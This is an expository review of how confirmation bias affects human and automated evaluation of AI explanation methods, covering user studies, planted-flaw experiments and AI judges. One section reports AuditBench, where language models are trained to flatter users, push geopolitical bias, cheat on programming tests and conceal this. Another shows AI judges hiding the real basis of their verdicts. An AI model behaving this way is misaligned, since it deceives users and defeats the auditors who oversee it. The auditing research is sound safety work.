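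Two other tendencies can be mistaken for confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary information. Someone with pure automation bias would accept a surprising explanation from a machine as readily as an expected one. Nickerson discusses acquiescence, in which people give whatever answer fits the questioner's apparent assumption. An acquiescent person might say yes to both "Is the model right?" and "Is the model wrong?" With confirmation bias, the response depends on what the person believed beforehand, so researchers need to know that belief to identify the bias.

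### How a method can succeed by agreeing with people

Even a mild preference for expected explanations can lead people to choose a useless method. Suppose a company has 100 models, of which 90 work as their users expect and 10 are faulty. One explanation method ignores the model and always gives the expected explanation. A second method's explanations depend on the model. It correctly describes 77 of the normal models and 8 of the faulty ones, but raises false alarms about the other 13 normal models and gives the expected explanation for the other 2 faulty ones.

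| Result for 100 models | Always gives the expected story | Depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations | 90 | 85 |
| Explanations that match what users expect | 100 | 79 |
| Faulty models found | 0 | 8 |

Users who judge by intuition will prefer the first method because it always gives the explanation they expect. It also has higher average accuracy, at 90% compared with 85%. But it finds none of the faulty models, and its explanations are no evidence of whether a model is faulty, because it gives the expected one either way. When the second method gives an unexpected explanation, the chance that the model is faulty rises from 10% to 8 in 21, or about 38%.

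Nickerson describes a similar trick, in which a mind reader can impress customers with descriptions that would fit almost anyone, as long as the customers don't ask whether a person with no special gift could have given the same descriptions.

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format allows, while a persuasive one gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations. By this definition, persuasion can be harmless or even necessary. For example, a 40-level decision tree that imitates a model may have to be cut to 10 levels before anyone can read it.

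Herman worries about researchers using human studies to decide which explanation methods are best. If people trust and understand explanations more when these match their expectations, methods that produce such explanations will tend to score higher. Those methods get published and other researchers copy them, perhaps without knowing why they scored well. Over time, a whole field could overfit to human taste, as a model can overfit to its training data. If a user's understanding of the model is wrong, an explanation could even score higher because it contains the same mistake.

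Herman points out that other fields have less reason to worry about confirmation bias. A machine translation system should produce what a good human translator would, so matching human expectations is close to the goal, but an explanation has to describe a model that may work in a way no human would expect.

Herman's paper is an argument and has no data on how far this has happened, but the history of saliency maps fits the argument. Researchers often judged the maps by eye, and guided backpropagation seemed good until Adebayo and colleagues tested it. One case is not enough to show that the whole field has drifted, but it shows that a method can become popular because its maps look good, before anyone checks whether they depend on the model.

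### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

At Princeton, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran 19 studies of visual explanations with 950 participants, 50 in each study. They tested four methods:

- Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for an ordinary image classifier.
- BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of a picture, so its heatmaps show the evidence it actually uses.
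- ProtoPNet is a classifier that compares parts of a picture with "prototypes", which are patches of training pictures.
- ProtoTree also uses prototypes but arranges the comparisons in a decision tree.

The classifiers identified either bird species or the subjects of everyday photographs. In the main studies, the researchers hid the names of the species and objects, so that people would have to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

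In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and tried to pick the correct answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method and pictures | Accepted when the model was right | Accepted when the model was wrong | Correct choice of four, model right | Correct choice of four, model wrong |
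|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |
| Grad-CAM, everyday photographs | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, everyday photographs | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% |

With every method, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. For Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and 67.2% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. If the model is right four times out of five, learning that a participant accepted a prediction raises the odds that it is right only from 4:1 to about 4.3:1. ProtoPNet did best, with a ratio of about 1.37.

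In the distinction task, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps usually found the right bird if the model had found it too, but did little better than guessing if the model was wrong. But when Kim and colleagues asked which of the four answers the model had chosen, participants identified 53.6% of its wrong choices. The heatmaps therefore gave people some information about what the model had predicted, but very little about whether it was right. A faithful explanation could easily have this limitation, because a model can reach a wrong answer from a sensible-looking part of the picture.

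Despite this, people valued the explanations. On average, they said that in low-risk settings, a model without explanations would need to be 6.2% more accurate before they would use it instead. In high-risk settings, it would need to be 10.9% more accurate.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. They may be right, but the study can't establish this because the researchers did not measure what participants believed beforehand, and they chose a task on which most people would have no opinion. The only obvious belief to confirm was that the model was right. Participants might have believed this because of automation bias or a reasonable guess that classifiers usually work. Some might also have said yes out of acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked.

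Kim and colleagues also did not include a group without explanations, reasoning that it would have had nothing to base its answers on because the names were hidden. This is a good reason to leave the group out of the distinction task, where people could only have guessed. In the agreement task, however, it would have shown how often people accept a prediction by default. If that rate was already around 65%, the explanations did not create the trust, and the main problem was that they did so little to expose mistakes.

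One part of the study did give some participants an expectation, by showing them the correct name of the subject in everyday photographs. They did slightly worse. When the model was right, their accuracy with Grad-CAM was 49.2%, compared with 51.2% for participants who didn't see the names. Kim and colleagues suggest that the names may have led people to favour heatmaps that neatly covered the named object. But with 50 people per group, this two-point difference could easily be chance.

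### Expecting the model to think as we do

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, included a group that saw no explanations. They propose that people project their own beliefs onto an AI, so without other information, they expect it to label a picture the way they would. In their theory, people who see a saliency map compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible label.

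The theory puts this into Bayes' rule. For a picture x, a label c and a saliency map e,

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The prior, P(c | x), is the probability that people give to the AI choosing label c before they see the map. The sum in the denominator runs over the possible labels c′. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), depends on how similar the map is to the one people would draw for that label:

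p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ(1 − similarity)]

Here λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike.

Suppose a picture shows a toaster and a quill, and someone is 80% sure that the AI labelled it "toaster". The saliency map has a similarity of 0.9 to the map they would draw for the quill and 0.3 to the one they would draw for the toaster. If λ is 4, the likelihood ratio in favour of "quill" is exp(4 × 0.6), or about 11. The odds of "quill" rise from 1/4 to about 11/4, so the person now thinks "quill" is about 73% likely.

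Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 pictures. Participants chose which of two labels the AI had given each picture, and other people drew the regions they thought important for each label. Participants who saw no explanations expected the AI to be correct on 73% of trials. The AI was correct on 30 of the 89 pictures, or 34%, because the researchers had deliberately included many mistakes. Saliency maps improved people's predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. The theory's predictions for individual pictures had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers, and the theory did better than a version that used only people's prior expectations.

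These people started with a strong expectation and moved away from it when the evidence pointed elsewhere, which helped most where the expectation was wrong. That looks more like ordinary updating than confirmation bias. It also offers another way to read the HIVE results. Without seeing any explanation, people in Yang and colleagues' study expected the AI to be right about as often as people in HIVE accepted the predictions they were shown. The tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

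However, the theory implies that people can fail to learn from a saliency map when they have no hypothesis for it to support. Suppose a classifier labels pictures by a watermark in the corner, which nobody would think to draw. Its saliency map would resemble none of the maps people had in mind. If it were equally unlike all of them, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and people would keep their original belief even though they hadn't discounted any evidence.

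People may also misjudge what counts as similar. HIVE found a correlation of only 0.06 between ProtoTree's similarity scores and people's ratings of the same matches. A person looking at the model's matches will often see resemblances the model did not use.

### Beliefs before and after an explanation

The most direct evidence of confirmation bias comes from *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), which measured people's beliefs twice. The study tested whether seeing an AI's explanations changes people's own understanding of the subject. It therefore examined learning from a model, not whether people understood the model itself.

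In the first experiment, 607 members of the public decided whether to lend money to strangers after seeing ten facts about each borrower. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. Half of the participants also saw a LIME explanation of each prediction. Finally, everyone decided on the first ten borrowers again without help.

At the start, people relied most on how agreeable a borrower was. The LIME explanations showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions. People gave it about 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, but went back to their old habit once the explanations were gone. People also believed to some extent that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay and patient ones more likely. The explanations matched these beliefs, which grew stronger and stayed that way. By the final round, the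 weight on competitiveness had risen by 149% and the weight on patience by 59%.

This made people's decisions worse. In the final round, those who had seen explanations were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those who had seen only predictions. Much of the gap came from refusing very competitive borrowers too often, including when the AI's overall prediction was repayment.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer beliefs from decisions in this experiment. Another difficulty is that the strengthened beliefs were about the traits with the longest bars in the explanations, while the belief that survived was about a trait with a very short bar. People may simply remember long bars better.

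The second experiment avoided the first of these problems. In it, 153 people from the German real-estate industry stated how much they thought three features added to or took from an apartment's price: its city, whether it had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then estimated the prices of eight apartments, either alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards they stated their beliefs about the features again.

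Predictions alone changed these beliefs no more than having no help did. The average change was about €165 in both groups, compared with €299 for people who saw SHAP values. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for example if the expert believed a balcony raised the price and the explanation also showed a positive effect. Overall, the experts' final beliefs followed confirming explanations about 50% more closely than conflicting ones.

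The asymmetry was largest for beliefs that experts held with high confidence. Each extra €100 in a SHAP value went with a change of about €15 in the final belief if the value conflicted with the expert's belief, and about €45 if it confirmed it. For beliefs held with low confidence, the figures were €34 and €45, and that difference was not statistically significant. This fits the idea that people defend entrenched beliefs most strongly, but the estimates are imprecise, so the contrast between high-confidence and low-confidence beliefs could be due to chance.

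Bauer and colleagues call the asymmetry confirmation bias because, in their view, a Bayesian would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with the prior belief. This holds if the reader knows how reliable the explanation is. The experts had to judge that for themselves, and a surprising explanation is some evidence of a faulty source. Suppose an expert is 80% sure that balconies raise prices, and thinks the system works properly half the time, giving the right direction, and otherwise picks a direction at random. The chance that the system worked properly is then 62% if the explanation agrees with the expert and 29% if it disagrees. Some of the experts' caution may therefore have been reasonable, and the more confident an expert was, the more caution would have been justified.

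Whether the cause was bias or caution, people who were confident and wrong would have learned the least, even though they most needed correcting.

The experts who had seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne also applied what they had learned to Chemnitz, a very different market where it may not have held. When they later priced an apartment there, they gave much more weight to the Green vote. In a district with few Green voters, they estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, compared with €4,752 from people who had had no help.

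### Confidence at work

Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, looked for the same bias outside the laboratory. At a public employment agency in Europe, counsellors judged whether newly unemployed people had a low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. They saw a model's assessment, kept or changed it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Counsellors at three job centres also saw the six features that, according to SHAP, had contributed most to the model's assessment, while counsellors at three other centres did not.

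Wan and colleagues inferred from the counsellors' decisions that they considered seven features important, including age and whether the person received a particular welfare payment. They compared cases in which at least four of these were among the SHAP features with cases in which none were. Showing the explanations raised confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four features matched than when none did. When the comparison cases had up to two matching features, the difference was only 0.03.

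The pattern is what confirmation bias would produce, and it comes from professionals doing their real jobs. But the reported p-values overstate the evidence. The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, then calculated significance as if they had assigned each case separately. There are only 20 ways to divide six centres into two groups of three, so a test that shuffled whole centres could not give a p-value below 0.05. The researchers also inferred the counsellors' supposed prior beliefs from decisions made after seeing the model's assessment and, in half of the centres, the explanation too.

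The study also did not show that the extra confidence was misplaced. If a counsellor has good reasons to think age matters, learning that the model relies on age might reasonably make them more confident. To show that this was a mistake, a study would have to find that the counsellors were no more accurate in the cases where they felt more confident.

### People who check an AI's answers

Someone who suspects an explanation is wrong can look for independent evidence, but confirmation bias can affect that search too. Recchia and colleagues studied this with language models, but their participants judged answers and the arguments for them, not explanations of how the models worked.

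In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen questions so that its original answer was right three times out of four. Participants' final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting that original answer. They moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong, which shows some ability to detect mistakes.

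Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall. It seemed to help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The second study gave people much more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer with reasons from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help, as average accuracy was 73% with it and 74% without it.

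After doing their own research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. Such support is easy to find, because a wrong answer can contain many true statements. In Nickerson's terms, participants may not have asked whether they would have found the same support if the conclusion had been false.

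A less damning possibility is that online sources may have been misleading or hard to interpret on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case an unbiased researcher could have gone wrong too. The best comparison is with people who researched the same questions without seeing an AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues had such a group, but of only ten people. Their average accuracy was also 73%, though their scores varied far more. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. If seeing the answer had strongly misled people, one might expect the group without it to do better on average, but ten people are too few to tell. Both models are old now, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, which makes deference more reasonable and the remaining mistakes harder to notice.

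### When early impressions hardly matter

If people defend their first impressions, the order in which they see a model's successes and failures should affect how they judge its later explanations. An earlier experiment found this effect. People who first saw a system do well relied on it too much, and people who first saw its mistakes underestimated it. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 people in two experiments and found that order had very little effect.

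Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real AI, so the researchers could choose when the mistakes appeared. In the first experiment, every participant saw correct boxes 60% of the time overall. Between the first and second halves, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

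The three groups placed the boxes about equally well and gave the AI average ratings of 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7. The one clear effect was small and limited to difficult pictures with misplaced boxes. On these, people's final boxes overlapped the AI's by 19% in the group that saw most of its mistakes early, and by 24% in the other two groups.

In the second experiment, people did two sessions and believed the AI had changed in between. The AI's performance in the first session made no significant difference to how much they agreed with it in the second or how much they said they trusted it. There were slight differences in how accurately they placed the boxes, which Pesenti and colleagues think may be noise.

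These null results are reassuring for people who correct a model's explanations in tasks like this one. They may not apply to loan decisions or identifying bird species, because participants could usually find the face in the photograph themselves, and an opinion about the AI matters less when people can see the answer. The experts in Bauer and colleagues' study could not look at an apartment and see how much of its price was due to the Green vote, so they had little except their own beliefs to check the explanation against.

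## Study designs that reduce the effect of prior belief

If a model does what people expect, someone who ignores its explanations can predict its output as well as someone who understands them. A study can therefore test an explanation only on cases where the researchers know the true answer and participants would expect a different one. HIVE's four-option task reduced the effect of prior beliefs by hiding the names of the birds. A stricter design uses a model that behaves oddly, so relying on prior beliefs leads people to the wrong answer.

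### Models that behave oddly

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, took this approach with two attribution methods, the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Their models were versions of BERT that answer a question by marking words in a Wikipedia passage. One was accurate. They trained another to follow a crude rule, marking the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appears. They also added distractor sentences, which mislead models but rarely people, to some passages.

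The 123 participants tried to predict each model's answer and then saw what it really was. Some saw the ten words with the highest attributions, and others saw no highlighting. The table gives the share of answers they predicted correctly:

| Highlighting | Accurate model | Accurate model, distractors | Odd model | Odd model, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 38% | 16% | 12% |
| Gradient | 79% | 49% | 69% | 72% |
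| Integrated gradients | 84% | 52% | 58% | 63% |

If the study had used only the accurate model, its results would have favoured integrated gradients, but with the odd model the plain gradient was 11 percentage points better than integrated gradients. Without highlighting, people gave the true answer 48% of the time with the odd model, and the model's answer only 16% of the time. They had not learned the model's rule, even though they saw its real answer after every question.

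In a second experiment, 48 people looked at highlights from two models and chose the model that would do better on new text. When the choice was between the accurate model and the odd one, they were right 89% of the time with gradient highlights and 95% with integrated gradients, not a significant difference. When a mediocre model replaced the odd one, they were right 85% of the time with the gradient and 52% with integrated gradients. About half of the comments on integrated gradients in that comparison complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant.

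The highlights stayed on the screen during the prediction test, so people could have scored well by picking an answer from the highlighted words without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal had removed explanations from their test to prevent this. González and colleagues reply that people can't learn a strange model from a few examples and will fall back on their beliefs if the explanations disappear. The results show which highlights ordinary people can use when a model surprises them, but not which method is more faithful. González and colleagues accept that an engineer might get more out of integrated gradients.

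They also suggest some easier precautions. Researchers can pay participants for accuracy instead of speed, because time pressure makes people rely more on what they already believe. Researchers can also invent a setting nobody has beliefs about, such as prescribing medicines to aliens.

### Writing the hypothesis down first

Beliefs also affect the researchers who interpret explanations. A doctor who sees fat in the liver highlighted on a scan may assume that the model has learned to recognise fatty liver. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, propose turning such an assumption into a test over many cases:

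1. Write the hypothesis as "if A, then B", where A defines the cases it covers and B describes what their attributions should look like.
2. Calculate the attributions for every case that A covers, and count how many satisfy B.
3. Choose a measure of the distance between two attributions that ignores anything irrelevant to the hypothesis.
4. Take one case that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference point, and find the median distance of the other cases from it. A small median means that the model treats the cases alike.
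5. Calculate how often a case that satisfies the hypothesis is closer to the reference point than a case that doesn't. This figure is called the AUC, and 0.5 is what chance would give.

Suppose the lender hypothesizes that when the model refuses someone with missed payments, at least half of the total attribution goes to those payments. For five such applicants, the shares are 90%, 60%, 55%, 45% and 20%, so three satisfy the hypothesis. If the reference point is the applicant with 60%, the distances are 30, 0, 5, 15 and 40 percentage points, with a median of 15. There are six ways to pair an applicant who satisfies the hypothesis with one who doesn't, and in five of them the applicant who satisfies it is closer to the reference point. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

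The method identified a known bias. Cinà and colleagues trained one version of BERT only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of a passage, and another on questions whose answers could be anywhere in the passage. They tested whether the first sentence received at least a given share of the attribution. As they raised that share to 50%, the median distance stayed small for the biased model but rose steadily and varied far more for the other.

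The method is limited because it assumes the attributions are faithful. In another experiment, a network judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it, and was right 91.5% of the time. Only the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes matter to the correct answer, but together they tended to get less than half of the SHAP attribution. Cinà and colleagues take this as proof that the network relied on spurious correlations. That follows only if the SHAP values describe the network correctly, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to doubt that they do. Changing the other shapes and running the network again would test more directly whether it relied on them.

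Researchers who write down their hypothesis in advance can still choose how to test it. In an experiment on artificial data, Cinà and colleagues changed their distance measure after seeing the first result, because the original measure included an irrelevant input. The median distance fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The change was sensible, but someone hoping for a match could make a less sensible one, so researchers should also fix the distance measure in advance.

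### Planting a flaw

Semantic match can test only hypotheses that someone has thought of. To find out whether explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects, researchers can plant one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, assessed X-rays of knees or identified breeds of dog. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to every training image of one class, such as the X-rays of children before puberty.

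To confirm that a network used the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many the network then put in the cue's class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% of the images moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue. This test identified the flawed networks without using any explanation.

When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions usually highlighted the tag, but they also highlighted it for normal networks that ignored it. On hand X-rays with a tag, the attribution maps' similarity to a map showing only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for the flawed network and 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal one. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on the tag. None of the attribution methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

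Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues but not others. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
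|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious about the flawed model when they had no warning, but no group rejected it. When people were warned, only those given TCAV rejected it. Someone has to supply the concept that TCAV tests, so its advantage depends on knowing what to test. People shown influential examples gave flawed and normal models the same median rating, which suggests that the examples lowered their opinion of a model whether or not it was flawed.

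*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studies cues that users don't know about, but reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect them. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as detection. On hand X-rays without the tag, most of the attribution maps from flawed and normal networks were only weakly similar by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb, so a program comparing them could have detected a difference. A person with no normal network for comparison might still see nothing wrong.

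### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind for language models. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. Some models flattered every user, while others subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests or gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

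The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model using different tools, then made ten guesses about that model's hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available, besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Raw text completion, with the investigator writing its own prompts | about 35% |
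| Summaries from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that read or changed a model's internal states helped on some models. On one set of models, sparse autoencoders raised the number of runs in which a bias against AI regulation was found from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, though text completion with a helper reached 15 of 16. On the models hardest to audit, 9 of the 12 tools gave worse results than chat alone.

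The investigator often failed to use good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The steered models also often produced confessions to faults they did not have, which misled the investigator. A tool can therefore provide the right information and still make the person or program using it less successful.

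The score is lenient in one respect, because it does not penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, whereas a lender would care about false accusations. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. They used an AI investigator partly because a person who has learned the answer cannot test a second tool on the same model. In an earlier game with human investigators, three of four teams found the hidden objective.

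### Simulated users and AI judges

Researchers also use software to stand in for human participants. In its simplest form, the simulated user is a small model trained on the same information that participants would see. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations helped such a program predict whether raising an input would raise a model's output. The program was right 99.7% of the time with LIME and 64.9% with SHAP, while people were right 69.4% and 41.4% of the time. When the task was to detect faulty training data, both the program and people did better with SHAP than with LIME.

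The program therefore identified the more useful method both times, but greatly overestimated how well people would do. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out human biases, so their program tests only whether an explanation contains the answer. People may still miss an answer that the program finds, but if a trained program can't find it, people probably won't either, and the lender can drop that explanation before recruiting anyone.

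Language models can fill in questionnaires without such training. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven models repeat a published study of causal and counterfactual explanations. The best two reproduced six of its nine statistical results. They did best at predicting outputs and worst at reporting confidence. Some of the agreement could be memory, because the original study may have been in the models' training data.

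People and AI judges agreed less in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which gave both the same kind of task. With GPT-4's own explanations, the accuracy of 28 people at predicting its answers rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Strong AI judges gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy and weak ones about 31, though those averages cover more models and questions. On the questions people answered, the AI judge made the same yes-or-no guess as they did about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. A developer who relied on the AI judges would have thought the explanations were very helpful and missed the unjustified rise in people's confidence.

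AI judges can also share the human weakness for a plausible story. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge answers to questions about images. Adding an ordinary justification cut the rejection of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7%, and of right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. To separate judgement from leniency, they used two measures from signal detection theory:

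d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. When calculated from the average percentages, d′ rises from 0.54 to 0.61 and c falls from −0.46 to −0.84, so the explanations mainly made the judges more lenient. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones.

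The effect varied between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The judges responded to the content of the explanations, since generic text that only looked like an explanation made them slightly stricter on average. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to be conservative often helped, but not with every model.

Other biases have less to do with explanations. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges favour answers labelled as new, and that the reasons they give rarely mention the label. It also cites evidence that they prefer longer answers and their own writing. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers differed from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning. This was true even of a model trained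 on data from psychology experiments. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias in both.

Simulated users make it practical to test hundreds of explanations. *ConSim* (2025) uses them for this purpose but states that they do not replace real people. Simulated users are a poor choice for measuring confidence, preference or the effect of prior belief, because those depend on the people who will use the explanation.

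### A protocol for the lender

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a large network and wants an explanation for each decision. It first has to choose a purpose for the explanations, which here is to help loan officers notice when the network rejects someone for a bad reason. Before anyone sees a result, the lender writes down the task, the outcome it will measure and how large a difference would matter. This step cannot show that the lender chose the right purpose.

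Next, the lender screens the candidate methods for faithfulness. It trains a test copy of the network on old records altered so that nearly everyone who applied by telephone appears to have defaulted. It confirms the flaw by switching applications from online to telephone and counting how many approvals become refusals. It trains a second copy on the unaltered records to count false alarms. The lender drops any method that misses the telephone cue in the flawed copy, reports it in the normal one, or gives much the same output for a network with random weights. It can also use a simulated user to drop explanations that don't contain the information officers would need.

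*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends this kind of check before any human study, because a study of unfaithful explanations might measure only a placebo effect. A method that passes the check may still miss a different flaw in the real network, and some of its explanations may not mention the cue. For example, if the flawed copy refused someone, "you would have been approved if you had applied online" exposes the flaw, while "you would have been approved with a higher income" may be just as true without revealing it.

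The lender then compares the surviving explanations on its officers. It assigns them at random to attributions, counterfactuals or no explanation, without telling them about the flaw, and first asks what they expect the network to rely on. Each officer predicts the flawed copy's decisions on 40 new applications. In 20 of them it decides as officers would expect, and in the other 20 the telephone cue reverses the decision. Some invented results show why the balance matters:

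| Explanation | Right on expected decisions | Right on surprising decisions | Total with 20 of each | Total with 36 expected and 4 surprising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 90% | 40% | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Counterfactuals | 80% | 65% | 29 of 40 | about 31 of 40 |

Counterfactuals do better in the balanced test, but attributions do better if most decisions are what officers expect. The surprising decisions matter more for this lender's purpose, so it should report results for expected and surprising decisions separately. It should also have officers review the normal copy, because an explanation that makes them suspicious of everything would look good on the flawed copy. An officer who has discovered the telephone cue can't test another explanation on the same flaw, so the lender will need either more officers or more planted flaws. Even a clear result applies only to these officers,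 these flaws and the conditions of the study.

The lender asks officers which explanation they prefer only after the comparison, and offers only those that did about equally well in it. Their answers cannot show which explanation is more accurate, and after a short trial may not predict which one officers will still be reading in six months.
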